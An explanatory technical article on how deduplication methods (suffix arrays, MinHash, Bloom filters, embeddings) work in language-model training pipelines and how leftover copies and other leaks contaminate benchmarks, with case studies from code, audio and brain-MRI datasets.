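The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", starting at letters 2 and 4. The suffixes starting at those letters, "anana" and "ana", both begin with "ana", so sorting all the suffixes alphabetically puts them next to each other. A program can therefore find every repeated string by going down the sorted list once and comparing each suffix with the next.

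Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a dataset into one text and built its suffix array. Where two documents shared at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row, they deleted the passage from one document and kept the rest of both. They chose the 50-token threshold after a statistical analysis of the data. In C4, 7.18% of the tokens were in such passages.

The method only matches passages of at least 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues also tested it on LM1B, a dataset of single sentences from the news, where 90% of the records are shorter than that. It misses even exact copies of these sentences, and many test questions are just as short. It also misses a longer copy if edits have left no 50 tokens in a row unchanged.

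Memory is another limit, because the array takes 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens. The program Lee and colleagues released also has to load the whole text into one machine's working memory, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on the DCLM-baseline collection.

### MinHash

MinHash, which Broder published in 1997, finds documents that are mostly the same. It treats each document as a set of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

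J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The questions "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Which planet is nearest to the Sun?" each contain six two-word runs. They share four ("which planet", "planet is", "to the" and "the Sun") out of eight distinct runs, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Lee and colleagues use runs of five tokens, which is stricter. Each question has three five-word runs, and all of them include the word that differs, so the similarity falls to zero.

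Changing one word lowers the similarity much less in a long document. Replacing a word in the middle of a 500-word text alters five of its 496 five-word runs, which gives a similarity of 491/501, or 0.98. About eleven scattered replacements lower the similarity to 0.8, a common threshold for calling two documents copies, even though about 98% of the words are still the same.

Computing the Jaccard similarity for every pair of documents would take too long, so the program estimates it from signatures. It applies a hash function to all the n-grams in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Across two documents, every n-gram is equally likely to have the smallest hash. If the n-gram with the smallest hash is in both documents, the program keeps the same number for both. Otherwise, it keeps different numbers. The probability that the numbers match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity.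 The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the resulting list of numbers is the document's signature.

Comparing all pairs of signatures would still be too slow. The program therefore cuts each signature into bands and picks out documents that agree on every number in at least one band, which it can find by hashing the bands. Lee and colleagues use r = 450 bands of b = 20 numbers each. For two documents with similarity s:

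- a given band matches with probability s^b;
- all r bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^b)^r;
- at least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

The top row of the next table gives the results for these settings. Pairs with a similarity of 0.5 almost never match, while pairs at 0.8 almost always do. The other rows apply the same formula to settings from later projects that need less computation.

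| Bands × numbers per band | Used for | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 × 20 | C4 and three other datasets | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 0.995 |
| 93 × 15 | Experiments for DCLM-baseline | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 26 × 11 | Web pages for Olmo 3 | 0.013 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 14 × 9 | PDFs for Olmo 3 | 0.027 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The last setting needs only 126 numbers per document instead of 9,000, but it misses 13% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8.

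A matching band only makes two documents candidates. Lee and colleagues then compute the edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. From this they get

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer document

and they count the pair as duplicates if the result is above 0.8. This check rejects documents that share many phrases but arrange them differently. It can't recover pairs that the banding missed. The two planet questions have an edit similarity of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, but the program would never compare them because they share no five-word run.

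Finally, the program puts documents in the same group if a chain of confirmed pairs connects them, so two members of a group may be less similar to each other than the threshold requires. Most groups in C4 (about 1.8 million) had only two documents, but 280 had more than 5,000 and one had 250,933.

MinHash can find copies that suffix arrays miss. C4 contains many automatically generated flight adverts that differ only in the cities, dates and number of flights, and those differences can break up every long run of identical text. But MinHash misses a short text copied into a long one. If a 5,000-word page quotes a 100-word exam question, the similarity between the page and the question is at most 96/4,996, or about 0.02. A suffix array would find the question if its wording is unchanged.

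### Bloom filters

MinHash needs a large index of signatures, which a much smaller Bloom filter can replace. The filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0. To store an item, the program hashes it with k functions and sets the bits at the k resulting positions to 1. To check an item, it looks at the same k positions. If any of them is 0, the item is new. If all are 1, the item is probably in the filter already, but other items may have set those bits, so a new item is sometimes wrongly identified as a copy.

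For n items and a false-positive rate ε, the best choices are

k = −ln ε / ln 2 and m = −n × ln ε / (ln 2)²

With ε = 0.01, this means about seven hash functions and 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are.

*DataComp-LM* stores every 13-token run from the documents it has processed so far. It deletes any paragraph or whole document in which more than 80% of the runs are already stored. Unlike MinHash, which compares documents in pairs, this method compares each document with everything processed before it. It can therefore delete a page made up of passages from ten different sites even though no single page resembles it.

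For a trillion tokens, a false-positive rate of 10⁻¹² would require 6.5 terabytes of memory. A rate of 0.01 requires a sixth of that and is accurate enough, because one false match can't delete a document by itself. Suppose a document has 100 runs and 60 of them have occurred before. For the document to reach the 80% threshold, at least 20 of the other 40 would have to be false matches, and the chance of that is less than one in 100 million. When the team tried rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on the same data, the program removed 20.47% of the text each time.

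The program skips paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, although this leaves short repeated lines in the data. With a minimum of five tokens, it deleted lines such as "1 stick of butter" from recipes, and models trained on the resulting data did worse on MMLU, whose questions are often short.

In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025) combine the two techniques by keeping the MinHash signatures but storing each band in its own Bloom filter. They estimate that this would shrink an index for 10 billion documents from 46 terabytes to 590 gigabytes. The filter shows only that a similar document exists, not which one, so the program can't check the pair's edit similarity or choose the better copy, and always keeps whichever came first.

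### Embeddings

Embeddings can help find copies that none of these methods can recognise, such as a cropped image or a question in entirely new words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes, and similar content gets similar lists. A program measures how close two lists are, often by treating them as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Abhishek and colleagues used embeddings to find the cropped and mirrored photographs in Fitzpatrick17k.

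One way to deduplicate a large text collection is to cluster the document embeddings and keep only one document from each group of close neighbours within a cluster. *DataComp-LM* tested this on about 100 million documents, using 11,000 clusters and discarding a quarter of the data. Models trained on the rest did worse. *DataComp-LM* suggests that the result depends heavily on the network that produces the embeddings, and reports that the method needs too much computation for the full collection.

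Embeddings are more practical for small, valuable datasets. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight language model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used embeddings to find programming problems in its training data that might paraphrase benchmark questions. A language model then judged whether a solution to the training problem would also solve the benchmark question after purely mechanical changes. Without this check, two different problems on the same topic could be mistaken for copies.

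### Two current pipelines

Developers usually start with strict methods that need little computation. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated the web pages for Olmo 3 in three stages. For the second and third stages, they split the data into shards, parts that a program processes separately.

| Stage | Shards | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering | – | 38.7 billion |
| Hashing | 1 | 12.8 billion |
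| MinHash | 32 | 9.8 billion |
| Suffix arrays | 57 | 9.7 billion |

(The appendix gives 12.7 billion documents after hashing and 56 shards for the last stage.)

MinHash would also find the identical documents that the hashing stage removes, but hashing takes much less computation and removes two thirds of the documents first. In the MinHash stage, the team computed the actual Jaccard similarity within each group of candidates to remove false matches. For groups of 500 or more documents, where this would take too long, they used a stricter MinHash setting instead.

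The last stage removed few documents but 14% of the text. It searched for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. It also deleted short unique fragments between repeated strings if the repeats made up at least 80% of the whole span. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether one copy of each repeated string is kept. This matters for leakage because a widely quoted exam passage would remain in the training data unless every copy were deleted.

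Deduplicated documents can still appear several times in training. After deduplication, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the web pages they rated highest, up to about seven times. Any test question on such a page would be repeated with it.

Beam's developers started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents left after hashing the extracted text. They then used MinHash to find candidate pairs and edit distance to reject false ones. For the English-language and technical web text, this second step cut the data from 111.0 to 52.7 trillion tokens. Reflection describes no suffix-array stage, so a passage quoted on two otherwise different pages would remain after deduplication.

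### Choices that let copies through

The right similarity threshold depends on how much harm a missed copy would do. An extra training copy wastes some computing, while a missed copy of a test item can distort a score. For the tasks in Beam's later training, Reflection treated two training samples as duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, but lowered the threshold to 0.80 when comparing a training sample with a test sample. These comparisons used runs of seven characters instead of five words, which makes them more tolerant of small edits because a changed word affects only the character runs that overlap it.

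Copies can also survive when nobody compares the collections that contain them with each other. Beam's developers sorted their web documents by subject and first deduplicated each subject separately, so this step could have missed two versions of a page if the classifier put one under mathematics and the other under general English. Reflection says it also deduplicated the entire mixture, which should catch such pairs, but doesn't report how much that removed. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated their web pages and PDFs separately, so a paper could remain in both forms.

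Sharding causes the same problem within one collection. If documents are split at random into 32 shards and each shard is deduplicated separately, two near-copies have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard, so both survive 97% of the time. Of ten near-copies, about 8.7 would survive on average, and of a thousand, 32. Deduplicating within shards therefore removes most copies of the most heavily copied pages but few copies of pages that appear only a few times, such as a test that has leaked to a handful of websites.

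*DataComp-LM* measured how many duplicates sharding misses by running MinHash on several finished datasets without sharding them. This would have removed another 45% of the documents from a dataset already deduplicated with MinHash and suffix arrays in 16 shards. It found almost nothing to remove from the official version of RefinedWeb, a similar dataset that *DataComp-LM* presumes was processed as a single shard. The check used looser settings than the original 16-shard run, which may account for some of the 45%. But its settings were also looser than those used for RefinedWeb, so sharding is the more likely explanation.

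Deduplicating DCLM-baseline as a whole would have removed 85% of its documents. Its makers had already run a Bloom filter, but separately on each of 100 shards, which misses copies in different shards. Sharding isn't the only cause of the remaining duplicates, because the Bloom filter also defines a copy differently from the method that produced the 85% figure.

*The Nordic Pile* (2023), a paper on a collection of Nordic-language text, describes one remedy, which is to compare the shards in pairs. Each shard has to be half the usual size so that two fit in memory together. The program deduplicates every pair of shards and then merges groups that share a document. For 32 shards, this takes 496 runs instead of 32.

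Developers may not want to remove every copy, because doing so leaves less training data. With one Bloom-filter setting, *DataComp-LM* projected that its whole collection would yield 1.3 trillion tokens if deduplicated as one shard and 3.9 trillion if split into 32. The many duplicates left in DCLM-baseline didn't seem to make the trained model worse. But a developer who cares only about the model's quality can tolerate copies that would make test results unreliable.

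When a program finds a group of copies, it needs a rule for which one to keep. Lee and colleagues kept the copy in the test or validation set and deleted the one in the training set, which prevents leakage between the parts of one dataset. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version of each web page. If somebody added a test question to a page after the first crawl, this rule keeps the version with the question. Beam's developers ranked copies by source and quality, and for identical code files they preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks.

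Looser matching also deletes documents that aren't really copies. MinHash flagged the Wikipedia articles on two Hum Awards, "Most Impactful Character" and "Best Actor in a Negative Role", as near-duplicates. Most of their text is the same template, but the winners are different. Reflection accepts some false positives to find more copies quickly, and it sometimes skips the full edit-distance check for very long documents and highly repetitive groups. Such mistakes remove training data but don't leak test answers. Raising the threshold to avoid them lets more edited copies through.

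## What removing copies at collection does to later contamination

Deduplicating a collection before splitting it keeps copies from being shared between training and test data in every later split, rather than in at most one. Even early deduplication leaves one copy of each item, including any public test question on a crawled page, so developers of language models also search their training data for known tests.

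### Why copies should go before the split

Suppose a dataset contains c copies of a record, and a researcher sends each record to the test set with probability t. Take one copy that has landed in the test set. Each of the other c − 1 copies also lands there with probability t, so all of them do with probability t^(c−1). The probability that at least one copy is in the training set is therefore

1 − t^(c−1)

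The table gives the results for a test set that holds a tenth of the data.

| Copies of the record | Chance that they end up on both sides | Chance that a copy in the test set has another in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.65 | almost 1 |

Most duplicate pairs stay together in the training set, where they do little harm. But when one copy lands in the test set, the other is usually in the training set. In five-fold cross-validation, the test fraction t is 0.2 and every record is tested once, so 80% of paired records are tested on a model that was trained on their other copy.

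Deduplicating before the split leaves one copy of each item, so c equals 1 and the probability is zero, however anyone later divides the data. This matters because people often repackage and resplit public datasets. DermaMNIST, for example, was made this way.

Deduplicating the training and test sets separately after the split doesn't remove the leak. If nine copies are in training and one is in the test set, one copy remains in each. When every record has exactly one duplicate, this even raises the share of test records with a copy in training from 90% to 95%, because it deletes test records only when their duplicate is also in the test set.

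A researcher can instead compare the two parts of the split and delete the copies from the training part, as Lee and colleagues did. This works, but it has to be repeated each time the data is split again.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, calculated the expected overlap between training and test sets for ten public code datasets, with 40% of the files in the test set. In JavaScript-150k, about 28% of the files he could process belonged to groups of near-duplicates, which averaged 3.7 files. By the formula, 60% of test files from pairs would have a copy in training, as would 94% of those from groups of four. Allamanis calculated that 24.1% of the whole test set would have a copy in training, which is consistent with these rates. For Concode, a collection of Java methods, the figure is 77.8%.

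Attempts had already been made to remove exact copies from all ten datasets. Splitting by software project reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. In Java-Large, it lowered the share of test files with a copy in training from 24.1% to 8.9%.

### Overlap that earlier deduplication missed

Early deduplication helps only if the program detects the copies. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set, even though both datasets had already been deduplicated by hashing. The figure was 4.9% for LM1B, the collection of news sentences, and 0.7% for a collection of English Wikipedia articles. Many of the news duplicates were copies of agency stories that several sites had published with slightly different formatting.

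To see whether this affected scores, they measured the perplexity of existing models on validation examples that had a copy in the training data and on those that didn't. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | All validation examples | With a copy in training | Without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, LM1B | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
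| GROVER-Base, RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

The official score for Transformer-XL is about 8% lower than its score on unique sentences. Some of the difference may not come from memorisation, since text repeated across many sites could also be easier to predict.

Lee and colleagues' training runs make it less likely that this explanation is complete. They trained models on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions, then tested them all on the same validation documents. The models did about equally well on documents without copies, but those trained on the original C4 did clearly better on documents with copies.

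### Scores with and without the copies

Allamanis trained several models on code that included duplicates, then tested each one with and without the test files that had a copy in the training set. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) makes the same comparison for a model that flags functions with security flaws. They scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guessing.

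| Task | Measure | With copied items | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token in JavaScript | Accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Same, names of variables and functions only | Accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Restore variable names in JavaScript | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Name a Java method | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Find security flaws, D2A | MCC | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Find security flaws, Juliet | MCC | 0.909 | 0.814 |
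| Find security flaws, Devign | MCC | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Find security flaws, Big-Vul | MCC | 0.830 | 0.829 |

Copies helped the model most with names, which are hard to guess unless it has seen the file. Allamanis found that the gap between the two scores widened as he made the token-prediction model larger. A bigger model can therefore beat a smaller one on a duplicated test set just by memorising more of it.

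D2A is an extreme case because 98% of its functions have a duplicate with the same label. The model found 63% of the functions labelled vulnerable when the test set included copied functions, but only 5% without them. Croft and colleagues also checked 70 of the functions labelled vulnerable and judged only 29% of the labels correct. A model that has memorised a copy can reproduce its label even if the label is wrong, but it may learn little from such labels that helps with new functions.

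The model's score on Big-Vul hardly changed, even though 17% of the dataset's functions have duplicates. The model evidently did about as well on the functions without duplicates.

Removing copied items changes the test, which weakens these comparisons. In JavaScript-150k, many near-duplicates are configuration files or successive versions of one file, and these may be easier than other code. A cleaner comparison keeps the test set fixed and removes the copies from the training set.

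*Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training* (Weck and Serra, 2023) looks for duplicate audio in SoundDesc, a set of 32,979 recordings from the BBC's sound-effects archive. The task is to find the recording that matches a written description. An audio-matching program found 3,601 pairs of recordings that were copies, reprocessed versions or overlapping excerpts. Of the 23,085 training recordings, 1,388 had such a match in the validation or test set.

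Weck and Serra trained one model on all the training recordings and another without those 1,388. As a control, they trained three more models, each without 1,388 recordings chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of descriptions for which the model ranked the right recording first.

| Training set | All test items | The 648 test items with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3 | 52.2 |
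| Copies removed | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| Same number removed at random | 29.8 to 30.2 | 49.7 to 50.4 |

Removing that much training data lowers the score by a little over one point, and removing the copies lowers it by about 3.4 points more. Without the copies in its training data, the model did worse on the copied test items than on the full test set, so those items weren't easier than the rest.

They didn't want to shrink the dataset, so they made a new split that puts matching recordings on the same side. The same type of model scored 27.3% on it. They then made another split that also groups recordings that share a date, recordist and topic, and the score fell to 20.4%. The test items differ between these splits, so some may be harder. Still, the further drop suggests that recordings from one session leak information even when none is a copy. Deduplication would not remove these recordings.

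### When duplicates belong in the data

Allamanis points out that some tools will process duplicates in real use. One program he tested restores readable variable names in code where they have been scrambled. Its users often submit code that contains well-known libraries, which the program is meant to recognise, so a test without copies would underestimate how useful it is. For code completion he recommends removing duplicates, because programmers paste copied blocks rather than typing them out token by token.

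He also suggests keeping all c copies in the dataset and weighting each by 1/c in training and scoring. This stops a heavily copied file from dominating an average, but it doesn't remove the overlap between training and test sets, so the researcher still has to keep all copies of a file on one side of the split.

### Deduplication leaves the last copy

A public benchmark's test set isn't part of the collection that the developer deduplicates. The deduplication program compares training documents only with one another, so it doesn't delete a test question that occurs only once. If a page containing the question occurs a hundred times, the program removes 99 copies and keeps one. It may keep more copies of the question if they appear on pages that otherwise differ.

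Decontamination compares the training data with a list of known tests, so it can remove every copy of a test item. Deduplication leaves one copy, but it works without a list, so it also removes extra copies of material that nobody has yet turned into a test. How much protection this gives depends on how many copies it takes to raise a model's score.

### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training data. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems. For each one, the model writes out a solution and a program checks the final answer. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

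Models trained on up to ten copies of the test problems scored about the same as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its maximum. The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics, so their scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

One copy did have a measurable effect on the loss, a per-token average that is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct solution. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that no amount of computing power would bring the loss below 3.594 for models trained on clean data, but nearly all the models trained with one copy of the test got below that limit. The limit is extrapolated from a few small models, so it is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of scores.

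Loss can fall without raising the score because a solution may be hundreds of tokens long, and a single mistake can make it wrong. Multiple-choice tests may be more sensitive, since the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. These experiments didn't include a multiple-choice test.

The models got the high scores by always choosing the most likely next token. When they instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, some heavily contaminated models scored up to 40 times lower. The models also reproduced memorised solutions less reliably when the solutions were long.

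Training for longer on new text dilutes the copies. In heavily contaminated models, this raised the test loss, as if the models were forgetting the solutions. The number of copies needed for this effect fell from 32 for the smallest model to one for a model with 93 million parameters.

The implications for large models are unclear. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so one copy made up 0.02% of the training data for the largest model in the study. In the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain Beam, one copy would make up about six tokens in every 100 million, which suggests a much weaker effect. But larger models in the study gained more from contamination at any given number of copies, and we can't tell from the study which trend would be stronger at a thousand times the size.

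For small models writing long answers, then, reducing a hundred copies to one would remove nearly all of the inflation. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that deduplication greatly reduces memorisation. When they trained their largest model for one pass on the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens it generated without a prompt were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with less than 0.2% when they trained on the deduplicated versions.

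Developers can partly undo this benefit by deliberately repeating documents, as Olmo 3's developers did up to about seven times. Seven is below the number at which scores rose in the MATH experiments, but a question that remained on several different pages after copies were removed could exceed that number.

### Current decontamination rules

Reflection's rule for Beam's pretraining data is simple to state. If G(x) is the set of distinct 13-token runs in a test item x, and G(d) is the set in a training document d, the program deletes the document when

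|G(x) ∩ G(d)| / |G(x)| ≥ 0.3

The denominator counts only the test item's runs, so the result doesn't fall when a question appears in the middle of a long page, as Jaccard similarity would.

A 40-token question has 28 different 13-token runs, if none repeats, and the rule deletes a document that contains at least nine of them. A document that quotes 21 tokens in a row has nine, so the rule deletes it. Changing one token in the middle of a full copy removes 13 runs and leaves 15, which is still enough. But changing the 13th and 26th tokens leaves only two, and the document stays in. A question of fewer than 13 tokens has no runs, so the rule can match it only if the item also includes something longer, such as the answer options.

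Reflection chose the run length and the 30% threshold after testing how many copies different settings missed and how many false matches they made. Its account of this step doesn't give the number of documents deleted.

The developers of K2-Horizon report their results in more detail. They adapted a program called decon from the developers of Olmo 3. It divides each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage. It then works as follows:

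1. It looks for any run of eight tokens that a training document shares with a question. The program's default is five, but the developers wanted longer overlaps.
2. It extends each match token by token.
3. It scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs and requiring a closer match for short items. A document that contains only the question scores lower than one that also has the answer.
4. It deletes the whole document if the score is at least 0.85.

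Matching documents made up at most 0.026% of any dataset, and 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets that had any matches. By the time of the report, the developers had deleted 88,625 documents and were still cleaning two datasets, which contained another 8,462 matching documents.

As in the *FLUX* scan, a small share of documents held many test items. The deleted documents contained 117,227 matches with MMLU, an average of about eight per question. For GSM8K, a school mathematics test, 966 documents contained 5,218 matches. The developers found no matches for AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

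*K2-Horizon* describes searching the training data for 208 benchmarks but cleaning it of only the 18 on which the developers report results. The data may therefore still contain items from more than 180 others. Anyone who tests the models on one of those benchmarks should first search the published training data.

The strict cut-off also left looser copies, those that scored below 0.85, in the data. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches that led to the completed deletions scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact.

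### Leaked items in 83 software benchmarks

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the training code of StarCoder, an open model released in 2023, for test items from 83 software-engineering benchmarks. StarCoder's developers had already used MinHash to remove near-duplicates from that code.

The researchers also used MinHash to compare the benchmarks with the training files. It flagged about 6,700 pairs. Two programmers then judged each pair, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 1,950 as copies. The table gives the results for some of the benchmarks.

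| Benchmark | Task | Items | Leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repair a short program | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognise copied code | 912 | 508 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Repair a program | 501 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in real software | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | Same | about 2,520 | 220 | 8.7% |
| HumanEval | Write a function | 164 | 3 | 1.8% |
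| APPS | Solve a programming problem | 10,000 | 108 | 1.1% |
| MBPP | Write a function | 974 | 4 | 0.4% |

(*LessLeak-Bench* gives 10.8% for APPS, but 108 of 10,000 is 1.1%.)

The mean leakage rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Excluding QuixBugs and correcting the APPS figure lowers the Python mean to 1.8%, and excluding BigCloneBench lowers the Java mean to 0.7%.

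QuixBugs shows why deduplication isn't enough to prevent contamination. Someone had copied the whole benchmark into another GitHub repository, and that repository was in the training data. Deduplication could have removed extra copies of the benchmark's files, but it would still have left one copy of each. BigCloneBench leaked mainly through a single repository, which matched 504 of the benchmark's items. Other benchmarks had drawn on the same sources as the training data, such as GitHub projects or solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming.

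The true rates are probably higher, because the programmers checked only the pairs that MinHash had flagged, and comparing whole files can miss a short problem inside a long file.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the largest StarCoder model they tested solved 4.4% of the leaked problems in the APPS test set on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. That ratio rests on very few solutions, since the published percentages fit a set of 45 leaked problems, of which the model solved six at least once in three attempts. The leaked problems may also have been easier, because people are more likely to post solutions to popular exercises.

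Even if memorisation caused the whole difference, it would barely affect the benchmark's overall score. If 45 of the 5,000 test problems leaked and each gained 3.5 points, the average would rise by about 0.03 points. Memorisation could affect the overall score on QuixBugs much more, since every item leaked.

### Tests that don't exist yet

StarCoder's training code dates from 2022 or earlier, before SWE-bench came out in October 2023 and its Verified version in August 2024. Removing known tests from that code could not have protected either benchmark, because their makers later built them from problem reports and fixes that were already public.

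Any decontamination before training relies on a list of known tests that has to be final before training starts, but people keep making new tests from old exams, websites and software projects for as long as the model is in use. Updating the list later doesn't help a finished model, because deleting a document from the training data doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

The remaining option for an existing model is to delete the leaked items from the test. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 83 benchmarks and published the cleaned versions. These have less leakage for StarCoder and for models built on it or trained on its data, but a model with different training data may have been trained on other test items. Each such model needs its own search, which is possible only if its developers release the training data or run the search themselves.

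Test makers can avoid much of the problem by using material written after the model's training data was collected. Such a test is new only for models trained before it appeared, and later crawls may pick it up, as happened with AIME 2024.

### Datasets that nobody compared with each other

Developers often pretrain a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller dataset for one task. If both datasets came from GitHub, a function in the fine-tuning test set may also be in the pretraining data, even if each dataset has no duplicates and a sound split.

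Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for this overlap between CodeSearchNet, a common pretraining dataset, and five fine-tuning datasets. Although CodeSearchNet's makers had deduplicated it before release, three of the five fine-tuning datasets overlapped substantially with it.

To measure the effect, the researchers pretrained two versions of the same model, one with the overlapping code and one without it. They fine-tuned both in the same way and tested them on the overlapping items. The version pretrained on the overlapping code did better. The test items were the same for both, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

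The gap was larger with fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the model, probably because they preserve more of what the model memorised in pretraining. One such method freezes the early layers, and another adds a few new parameters and leaves the old ones unchanged. These methods are popular because they need less computing power, so research groups with small budgets may be especially exposed to this leak.

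Hernández López and colleagues recommend removing from the fine-tuning test set anything that also occurs in the pretraining data. This requires comparing the two datasets directly, which researchers can't do when the model's pretraining data is undisclosed.

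## Leakage that deduplication does not remove

Some leaks would remain even if developers compared all their datasets and deleted every copy, because these leaks don't involve copies. Two scans of one patient are different images. Files from one hospital can share a recognisable format even though no two pictures are alike. A model can also learn to answer a test question from a training problem that has hardly any words in common with it. Two studies from 2026 examine such leaks, one in brain scans and the other in the training data of Olmo 3.

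### Three leaks in one collection of brain scans

In October 2026, Vangala, Guda and colleagues published *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, an audit of the public datasets behind much of the research on recognising brain tumours in MRI scans. The most widely used is a Kaggle collection with 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images. A network has to classify each image as one of three kinds of tumour or as showing no tumour. Masoud Nickparvar made the collection by merging three older ones, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. Researchers routinely report accuracies above 98% on such data.

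The team looked for copied images by shrinking every picture to 64 × 64 grey pixels and computing the correlation between each test image and each training image. Changes in brightness or contrast don't affect this measure. They counted two images as copies if their correlation was at least 0.98, and 460 test images (28.8%) had a copy in the training set. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still gave 432, so the count depends little on the cut-off. None of the copies was identical byte for byte, so hashing the files would have missed them all.

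A common image hash failed in the opposite way, by flagging images that weren't copies. It condenses an image to 64 bits that record where the picture gets lighter or darker, and treats two images as copies if at most five bits differ. The team tried it on a control set of chest X-rays in which they had found no copies by comparing bytes or correlations. The hash flagged 93% of the control's test images, which isn't a credible rate of true copies. Chest X-rays show the same anatomy in nearly the same pose, so their light and dark areas match even when the patients differ. Brain scans have the same problem, and the hash flagged 63% of the Kaggle test set. The control isn't an independent check of correlation, because the team relied partly on correlation to establish that the control was clean.

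Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, had similar trouble with another hash on the Kaggle collection. Only 5,786 of the 8,922 pairs that the hash matched passed a pixel comparison. In a trial run without that comparison, false matches linked 1,500 training images into a single group.

The Kaggle files have no patient numbers, but the original Figshare release does. Its 3,064 images are slices from only 233 patients. By matching the Kaggle images to these originals, Vangala and colleagues identified the patient for 201 test images, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice of the same patient in the training set. The 201 images are only 12.6% of the test set, and the rate for the others is unknown because SARTAJ and Br35H have no patient numbers. Figshare stores each image column by column, so a program that reads it row by row finds no matches,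 which can be mistaken for a lack of shared patients.

The merger caused another leak. Asare matched 391 of the 400 test images without a tumour to Br35H, while most tumour images come from elsewhere. Anything that distinguishes Br35H files therefore helps predict the diagnosis. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as dimensions, size in bytes, colour mode and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 0.967 on the same task, and the best of nine networks scored 0.989.

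A detailed picture compresses less well and makes a bigger file, so the team overstates slightly in describing these properties as free of anatomy. The networks receive only pixels resized to a fixed grid, not the file properties, so the 0.959 shows that a strong clue to the label exists, but not that any network uses it. As with the mammograms, other traces of how the files were made may survive resizing.

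This kind of clue doesn't always inflate the test score. On the chest X-rays, the same classifier scored 0.992 in cross-validation on the training set but 0.496 on the official test set, where the link between file properties and diagnosis evidently didn't hold.

### Why removing the copies barely changed the scores

Vangala and colleagues trained each of nine networks three times on the Kaggle training set. They scored every network on the full test set and on the 1,140 test images without a copy. Leaving out the copies raised balanced accuracy by 0.009 on average. The table shows six of the networks.

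| Network | Full test set | Without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple custom network | 0.589 | 0.622 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 |

They conclude that a score can stay the same after deduplication even if the benchmark is unsound. But the score may have stayed the same because the copies did no harm.

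Copies couldn't have raised the score much on such an easy test. If ConvNeXt-T had classified every copy and 95% of the other images correctly, its score on the full test set would have been about 0.2875 + 0.7125 × 0.95 = 0.964, or 1.4 points above the actual 0.950. Its scores varied by only 0.002 or 0.003 between runs, so a gain of that size would have been detectable.

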